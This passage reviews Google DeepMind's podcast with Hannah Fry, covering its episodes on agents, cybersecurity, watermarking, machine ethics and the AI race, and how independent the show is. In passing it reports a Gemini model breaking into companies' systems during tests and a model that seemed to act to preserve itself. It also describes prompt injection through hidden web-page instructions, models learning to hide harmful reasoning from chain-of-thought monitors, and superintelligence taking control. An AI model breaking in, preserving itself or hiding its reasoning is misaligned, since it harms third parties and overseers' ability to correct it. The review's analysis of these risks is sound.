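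The edited text also omits a short discussion of unequal access to agents but keeps a related question from Fry. She suggested that people would buy whichever assistant gave them an advantage, just as they would want the driverless car that saves their own life. Gabriel replied that assistants do not have to compete in a chaotic market and might serve everybody better if they coordinated. He did not say who would run the coordinated system or why somebody with a better assistant would join it.

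Fry's guests also discuss whether an AI could itself deserve moral concern. Murray Shanahan talked with her about consciousness in April 2025, and Legg returned to the subject that December. Legg doesn't think today's systems are conscious. He had asked leading experts whether a future Gemini would be conscious if it had a humanoid body, learned, remembered its own history and talked about its consciousness. Some said probably yes and others probably no, but none was sure. He is certain only that the public will disagree too.

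### Hackers, crowds of agents and watermarks

The show has spent 72 minutes on cybersecurity, across two episodes in October 2025 with Four Flynn, who runs security at Google DeepMind. DeepMind's reading list included a Google report on how attackers misuse generative AI and an introduction to CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws in software.

The second part was about tricks played on people and defences such as passkeys. A passkey is a secret stored on a phone or computer that works only with the website it was made for, so even a convincing fake login page gets nothing it can use. Passkeys help less once an AI agent is working inside an account, because an attacker can try to mislead the agent instead of attacking the login, perhaps with instructions hidden on a web page.

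The June 2026 episode "When millions of AI agents meet" returned to Gabriel's subject. DeepMind names no guests in its notes but recommends three papers, all by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at the company. *Distributional AGI Safety* argues that general intelligence may first appear in a group of specialised agents that can do together what none could do alone. If so, a company that tests each model separately could miss it.

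The conversation spends seven minutes on delegation. If an assistant hires a second agent to book a trip, and that agent hires a third, it may be hard to tell who authorised what or who is responsible when something goes wrong. The conversation also spends about three minutes on "cognitive monoculture", the risk that agents built on the same few models will make the same mistake. Millions of them might then sell the same shares or trust the same false web page, and having more agents check their work would help little if the checkers were prone to the same mistake.

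The October 2026 episode was about SynthID, DeepMind's watermarking system. When a language model writes, it usually has several plausible choices for the next word. SynthID uses a secret key to calculate a score for each candidate, then makes high-scoring words more likely to be chosen. Readers don't notice the difference, but software with the key can add up the scores to check for the watermark.

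In a simplified version of watermarking, half of all words would score a point by chance. An unmarked 200-word passage would average 100 points, and fewer than one in 10,000 would reach 130. With only 20 words, about one in eight would reach the equivalent score of 13. Watermarks are therefore unreliable on short texts, and heavy rewriting can remove them.

Almost nine minutes of the episode are about SynthID Bio, which watermarks AI-designed proteins. DeepMind says the watermark doesn't affect how the proteins work. It could help investigators trace a design to the tool that made it, but it would not show whether the protein is dangerous, and somebody planning harm could use a tool that doesn't add a watermark.

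### Legg's "system two safety"

Legg's proposal starts from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between two kinds of thinking: system one, which is fast and instinctive, and system two, which is slow and deliberate. In Google DeepMind's episode of 11 December 2025, Legg says that a gut reaction is often not enough for a hard ethical choice. Lying is usually wrong, for instance, but it may be right to lie to people who are hunting somebody in order to kill them. He wants AI to work through such cases in the open, as follows:

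1. The model writes out the situation, the actions it could take and their likely consequences.
2. It judges them against the ethical principles and norms its developers want it to follow, and then decides.
3. People read this chain of thought to see why it chose as it did.
4. Researchers check that the written reasoning matches what the model is really trying to do, using interpretability, which looks inside the model.

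The last step matters because a model could write a respectable argument for a decision it had reached in some other way. Legg also wants to know a system's intentions, since we judge somebody who hurts us on purpose differently from somebody who bumps into us by accident. He thinks an AI that reasons well could in principle become more ethical than people, because it would apply its principles more consistently. He also thinks the method could still work for a superintelligence, because an AI's ethics might improve as its intelligence grew.

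Fry had two good objections. She first asked how a machine that does not live as humans do could be grounded in human ethics. Legg answered that there is no single human ethics, that models already absorb a lot about different cultures from their training data, and that agents and robots will learn more by acting in the world. Fry then pointed out that saving as many lives as possible is a reasonable rule for driverless cars but a terrible one for a surgeon, who must not kill one healthy patient to save five others. She asked how Legg would make sure the AI reasoned in the right direction.

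"You can't guarantee everything," he replied. He said that no honest surgeon promises an operation is 100% safe, and that developers have to test a system before release, watch it in use, and withdraw it if it fails too often. This is candid, but it doesn't answer Fry's question about direction. Consistency is good only if the principles are right, and an AI that consistently followed the driverless-car rule in a hospital would be a disaster. The comparison with surgery is also limited, because a patient agrees to the risk and a failed operation harms one person, whereas nobody can count on withdrawing a superintelligence that has gone wrong.

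The third step, reading the reasoning, is already possible. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, finds it remarkable that systems once feared as black boxes "just think in English". But he told Wiblin that this was "also very fragile". In July 2025 Nanda, Legg, Dragan, Krakovna and Irving were among some 40 researchers who signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper about how to keep models' reasoning readable.

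They argued that a model needs written reasoning as working memory for long problems, so a complicated plan to do harm would probably show up in the text. Developers could lose this way to spot harmful plans. If developers penalise a model for bad thoughts, it may learn to hide them, and new designs might reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read.

The fourth step matters more when the written reasoning is less reliable. In their July 2026 episode, Fry and Nanda spend nearly 17 minutes on interpretability techniques and almost 14 on checking models for safety. One technique is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break a model's internal activity down into separate concepts. It has produced striking results about what models represent, but Nanda's team reported in March 2025 that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the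 team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders.

Looking closely at a model can still correct a mistaken impression. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose podcast Wiblin presents, that his team had investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and found that it was confused. Legg wants to draw this distinction between intention and accident, and the model's behaviour alone had wrongly suggested intention.

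### The race

In a December 2025 episode, Fry reminded Hassabis that he had recently said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and perhaps cured cancer first. He explained that he had originally planned to approach AGI step by step, studying each system and its safety, while releasing specialised tools like AlphaFold along the way. Then chatbots proved popular, which led to what he called a "pretty crazy race condition", with companies and even states rushing to overtake one another, making rigorous science harder. An investor friend had told him the competition was ten times as intense as in the dot-com years.

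He thought the race had benefits too. It brought in more money and talent, and the public could now use systems only a few months behind the best, which helped governments understand them. He also expected business customers to encourage caution, because a company that rents an AI agent will want to know what limits it has. That pressure should help where an agent might wreck the customer's own data, but it gives a supplier much less reason to worry about harm to everybody else.

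Hassabis worried that in two or three years millions of agents might be roaming the internet, and said DeepMind was working on cyber defences for that. He also worried that countries were not cooperating. He said geopolitical tension was making agreement harder than ever, and pointed to how little countries had managed on climate change. He hoped governments would "see sense" as voters felt the power of the products they used.

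Fry asked whether it would take an incident for countries to agree on basic AI standards. Hassabis hoped not, but thought a rogue state or group, or somebody building on a freely available model, might cause one. With luck, it would be medium-sized and serve as a warning that might lead countries to agree. But the first incident could be larger, and a frightened government might speed up its AI development instead.

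Neither Hassabis nor Legg discussed slowing down in any detail. Legg said global competition might make it impossible to stop the development of superintelligence, then moved on to how to make one ethical. He said his main concern now was what happens if AGI arrives and is "reasonably safe", which leaves out the outcome that most alarms many safety researchers, an AGI that isn't safe. Neither man explained how an AI might acquire goals of its own and resist correction, although in 2024 Hassabis had described systems going wrong by themselves as a separate danger from misuse.

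The show has given less attention to environmental impact and military use than to bias, hacking or the manners of chatbots. The research behind Gabriel's episode also covered the environmental impact of assistants, according to Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*, but the episode's timecodes include no segment on it. Military use does not come up in the December 2025 conversations with Legg or Hassabis, and it is not the stated subject of any of the 53 episodes.

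## How has the show been received, and how independent is it?

These omissions don't seem to bother listeners. They rate the show 4.9 out of 5 on average, from about 1,600 ratings, according to Rephonic's *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, a commercial podcast database entry from the winter of 2025–26. A Canadian reviewer praised Fry as "so well prepared, empathetic, enthusiastic", and a reviewer in Singapore wanted more about chess. An American gave the show four stars under the heading "Press releases", with no further comment. The average is probably higher than it would be if every listener rated the show, because people who dislike a podcast tend to stop listening without rating it, and DeepMind asks in its show notes for a review "if you enjoyed this episode".

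The mathematician Vanessa Rivera-Quinones reviewed the first season warmly in the American Mathematical Society's *Diving into the DeepMind podcast* (October 2019). She most enjoyed the analogies between AI and human experience, chose the ethics episode as one of her three favourites, and thought the series made AI research more accessible, which was DeepMind's aim. She mostly retold what the guests had said and did not discuss how DeepMind's ownership of the show might affect it.

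Other listeners have used the podcast as a source, posting excerpts and summaries of Legg's and Hassabis's comments on AGI to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. These posts make it easy to compare old forecasts with new ones, which is an advantage of a company putting its leaders on record at length.

### Charts and awards

Rephonic also recorded the show's positions in Apple's science charts, which ranged from 17th in Italy to 130th in Germany, with Britain at 23rd. According to My Podcast Data, it moved between 33rd and 70th in Britain from 7 to 16 June 2026. The latest episode was then three months old and the next was a week away, so people were evidently listening to older episodes. On Spotify's British science chart, the show was 28th or 29th in late March and fell to 49th by 4 April. These rankings are only relative, and Rephonic charges for its estimate of audience size.

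DeepMind made the podcast for people with no technical background, but many listeners may have one. Rephonic's list of shows with a similar audience includes *Machine Learning Street Talk*, *Practical AI* and *Latent Space: The AI Engineer Podcast*.

In the January 2022 trailer, DeepMind called the podcast "chart-topping" without naming a chart. None of the chart rankings above is a number one, but they date from about four years later, so the claim may have been true at the time.

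During the second season, DeepMind's description of the podcast on Apple Podcasts included the term "award-nominated". By 2025, the description on Metacast, a podcast app, had changed to "award-winning". In between, the show won a gold at the 2022 Lovie Awards, which are European prizes for work on the internet, and the People's Lovie in the same category. According to Auddy's *The Lovie Awards*, judges from the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences choose the golds and the public votes for the People's Lovie. The Webby Awards' page on the podcast lists two further nominations from 2023, one for science and education and one for technology.

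The podcast won one of two golds for branded podcasts at The Lovie Awards (*Best Branded Podcast or Segment*, 2022), a category that DeepMind's description does not name. The other gold went to a podcast for the robot maker ABB Robotics, and the credits for DeepMind's entry include the company's head of creative and marketing. The prize is good evidence that DeepMind makes a better podcast than most companies do, but the judges were not comparing it with journalism.

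### Who gets to speak

DeepMind's description also promises "No hype. No spin, just compelling discussions and grand scientific ambition". Spin is hard to notice if nobody on a show has reason to disagree with the company, so the table shows how many guests came from outside Alphabet. It counts a guest once for each episode, using the show notes that My Podcast Data and Moon FM reproduce.

| Period | Episodes | Guest appearances | By people outside Alphabet | Episodes with an outside guest |
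|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | 33 | 3 | 2 |
| 2022 | 9 | 41 | 5 | 3 |
| August 2024 to November 2026 | 36 | 42 | 3 | 2 |

The last row may be slightly low, because DeepMind names nobody in the notes to three of the 2026 episodes. The recent outsiders are Nurse and Doudna, both at the AI for Science Forum, and Fan Hui, the first professional Go player to face AlphaGo. Fan appeared for less than six minutes at the end of Silver's episode, and he had already co-authored DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. The guests from Waymo, which makes driverless cars, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, work for other parts of Alphabet. Shanahan and Ghahramani are university professors, but DeepMind employs them too.

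Outsiders made up only about a tenth of the voices in the two documentary seasons and a slightly smaller share since. The share of episodes with at least one outsider fell more sharply, from a third in 2022 to one in eighteen since the show returned. In 2019 Fildes and Christie asked listeners whether the series should look beyond DeepMind, but in practice it has done so less.

The early guests from outside DeepMind could explain what its technology was like to use, but none were critics, and all had some reason to wish the company well. Pearse Keane, the eye specialist, worked at a hospital that was DeepMind's research partner. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had written a book about AlphaZero, with an introduction by Hassabis. Meredith Palmer, the Princeton ecologist in the 2022 science episode, had co-written a post about using AI in ecology for DeepMind's blog.

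An insider is often the right guest to explain how a system works. Jumper can describe how his team built AlphaFold as no outsider could, and Fry gets three-quarters of an hour with him because DeepMind commissions the show. But someone who had tried one of the company's systems and given up on it would be better able to explain where it fails. In the early seasons, the reading lists made up for the lack of such guests, but the links that the two directories preserve from 2024 onwards lead almost entirely to Google's own papers, products and announcements, or to films about DeepMind.

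### Episodes that come with a launch

At least seven of the 36 recent episodes accompanied a new model, tool or feature. In 2024, Fry covered NotebookLM, a research assistant that had recently begun turning users' documents into podcasts, and Gemini 2.0, which Google had announced the day before the episode. In 2025, she covered Genie 3, which generates worlds that users can explore, and DeepMind put its announcement of CodeMender at the top of the reading list for the first cybersecurity episode. WeatherNext 3, SynthID Bio and AlphaGenome 2 featured in three consecutive episodes between 9 September and 11 November 2026.

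A looser count would add the episodes on Waymo, on Google's creative tools and on Project Astra, which was then a prototype assistant. That brings the total to ten, or more than a quarter.

An episode about a new product can avoid becoming an advertisement. Fry and Battaglia spent about seven of the weather episode's 44 minutes on WeatherNext 3. They spent more time on Hurricane Melissa, and slightly more on how AI forecasts differ from traditional ones. The timing is still a problem, because at launch the makers can mostly describe what they hope a system will do, and users have had little chance to find its faults. Fry could correct for this by returning to the same systems a year or two later. But the two projects she has revisited for a whole episode, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, are among the company's greatest successes.

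### How hard Fry pushes

Fry asks good questions about ideas. She quotes guests' earlier statements back to them, as she did with Hassabis's wish that AI had stayed in the laboratory longer. She also notices when an answer leaves people out, and in the December 2025 interviews she pressed both founders on job losses and how societies would share the gains.

Fry is gentler about Google itself. In her interview with Hassabis, she called Gemini 3 "an exceptional model". She may well have been right, but praise for a product is less convincing on its maker's own podcast, and listeners have to look elsewhere for the model's weaknesses.

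She also asked Hassabis whether AI was in a financial bubble. He thought parts of the industry probably were, and gave the example of start-ups that had barely begun but were raising money at valuations of tens of billions of dollars. He said the big technology companies had real businesses behind their valuations. Much of his answer was about why Google would do well whatever happened. It makes its own AI chips, and it can build Gemini into products that already earn a lot of money.

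Fry did not challenge this. It is a reasonable case for Google's prospects, but a crash would also affect the jobs and pensions of people with no stake in the company. Google's heavy spending on data centres is one reason people worry about a bubble. A business reporter would probably have asked what happens if that spending doesn't pay off.

Fry's best objections are usually ones a guest can safely accept. Silver lost nothing by agreeing that a heart rate of zero is a bad target, and Legg could admit that he had no guarantee of safety. An employee would find it much harder to discuss whether Google released something too early, particularly when the person who commissions and produces the programme also works for the company.

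Google DeepMind is open about paying for the show, in both the title and the credits. Less is public about Fry's terms, though the Webby Awards' page lists her as a freelancer. DeepMind introduces her as an academic and a regular BBC presenter, which gives the podcast some of the trust people have in universities and the BBC. She has a chair at Cambridge and plenty of television work, so she is unlikely to depend on DeepMind for her living, but the company decides whether to hire her again.

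The Webby entry and the podcast's credits don't show what DeepMind pays Fry, whether it sees her questions in advance, or who approves the final edit. If an episode lacks an awkward question, listeners can't tell whether Fry didn't ask it or someone cut it.

### Fry on television

Fry's work for other employers gives some idea of what she does with more freedom. The BBC commissioned *AI Confidential*, a three-part series shown on BBC Two in February 2026, according to Televisual's *BBC books science from Curious, Open Mike, Double Act*. The Irish Times' *AI Confidential with Hannah Fry* (2026) describes the first episode, which was about people's relationships with chatbots. Fry met a Dutchman who was in love with his AI companion, and an entrepreneur, Justin Harrison, who had made an AI version of his late mother. Fry, who had recently lost her father, asked Harrison, "Isn't grief necessary?"

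She also told the story of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to break into Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 to kill the queen with a crossbow. A companion he had created with the chatbot Replika had encouraged him. Fry put the case to Replika's creator, Eugenia Kuyda, who replied that a knife maker is not to blame for a stabbing. Later in the programme, Kuyda said she was stepping back from Replika, after users complained about the effects of deep friendships with a machine.

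The podcast has covered the same subject with Gabriel and Hassabis, but not with anyone who had experienced it. None of the guests DeepMind names in its show notes appears because an AI system harmed them. According to the Open University, whose academics advised on the BBC series, Fry said that sitting with people whose lives an algorithm's decision had ruined changed how she saw the things she had been studying in theory.

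Television is also biased, towards extreme cases. Very few people who use a companion chatbot marry it or attack a palace, so Gabriel's account of what makes such a relationship good or bad is more useful to the others. Harrison and Kuyda also don't work for Google, so Fry's interviews with them are only indirect evidence of how she would question DeepMind if somebody else were paying her.

Another of her series, *The Future with Hannah Fry*, reached BBC Two in May 2026, with a second run in the autumn. Middleton (2026) reports in *BBC buys Bloomberg Original From TVF International with Hannah Fry* that the BBC bought the series, which Bloomberg had originally commissioned. For the episode on superintelligence, Fry watched robots learning at Berkeley, met leading AI scientists and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to explore what intelligence is. Windfall Films' synopsis,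 *The Future with Hannah Fry Series 2*, covers whether superintelligent AI is inevitable and what would then become of humanity.

The Irish Times' *The Future with Hannah Fry on BBC Two* (2026), published on 28 October, asks in its headline whether AI could do to us what we did to gorillas by putting them in zoos. People often use this comparison to explain the danger of losing control of AI. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. A superintelligence might put humans in the same position, even if it had nothing against them.

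The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularized this argument. DeepMind included his BBC lectures in the reading list for a January 2022 episode, but has never named him as a guest. When Fry discussed superintelligence with Legg, they spent much more time on how to make it ethical than on how it might take control.

### Three controversies

DeepMind's surviving show notes also don't mention three controversies that a reporter would probably have raised. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. "Out of the lab", the 2019 episode that covered medicine, featured DeepMind's work with a different hospital, Moorfields. Rivera-Quinones's summary of the episode doesn't mention the Royal Free either.

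In September 2026 the *Indian Express* reported that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during tests. Two months later Fry talked to Kavukcuoglu about Gemini for 47 minutes, which gave her an obvious opportunity to ask about the break-ins. The episode notes don't mention them, but this is weak evidence that she didn't ask, since the notes are only a few sentences long and leave out most of the conversation.

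The show's handling of weapons is better evidence of how independent it is. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis was one of the two executives who signed the blog post announcing the new principles. The subject did not come up when Fry interviewed him that December.
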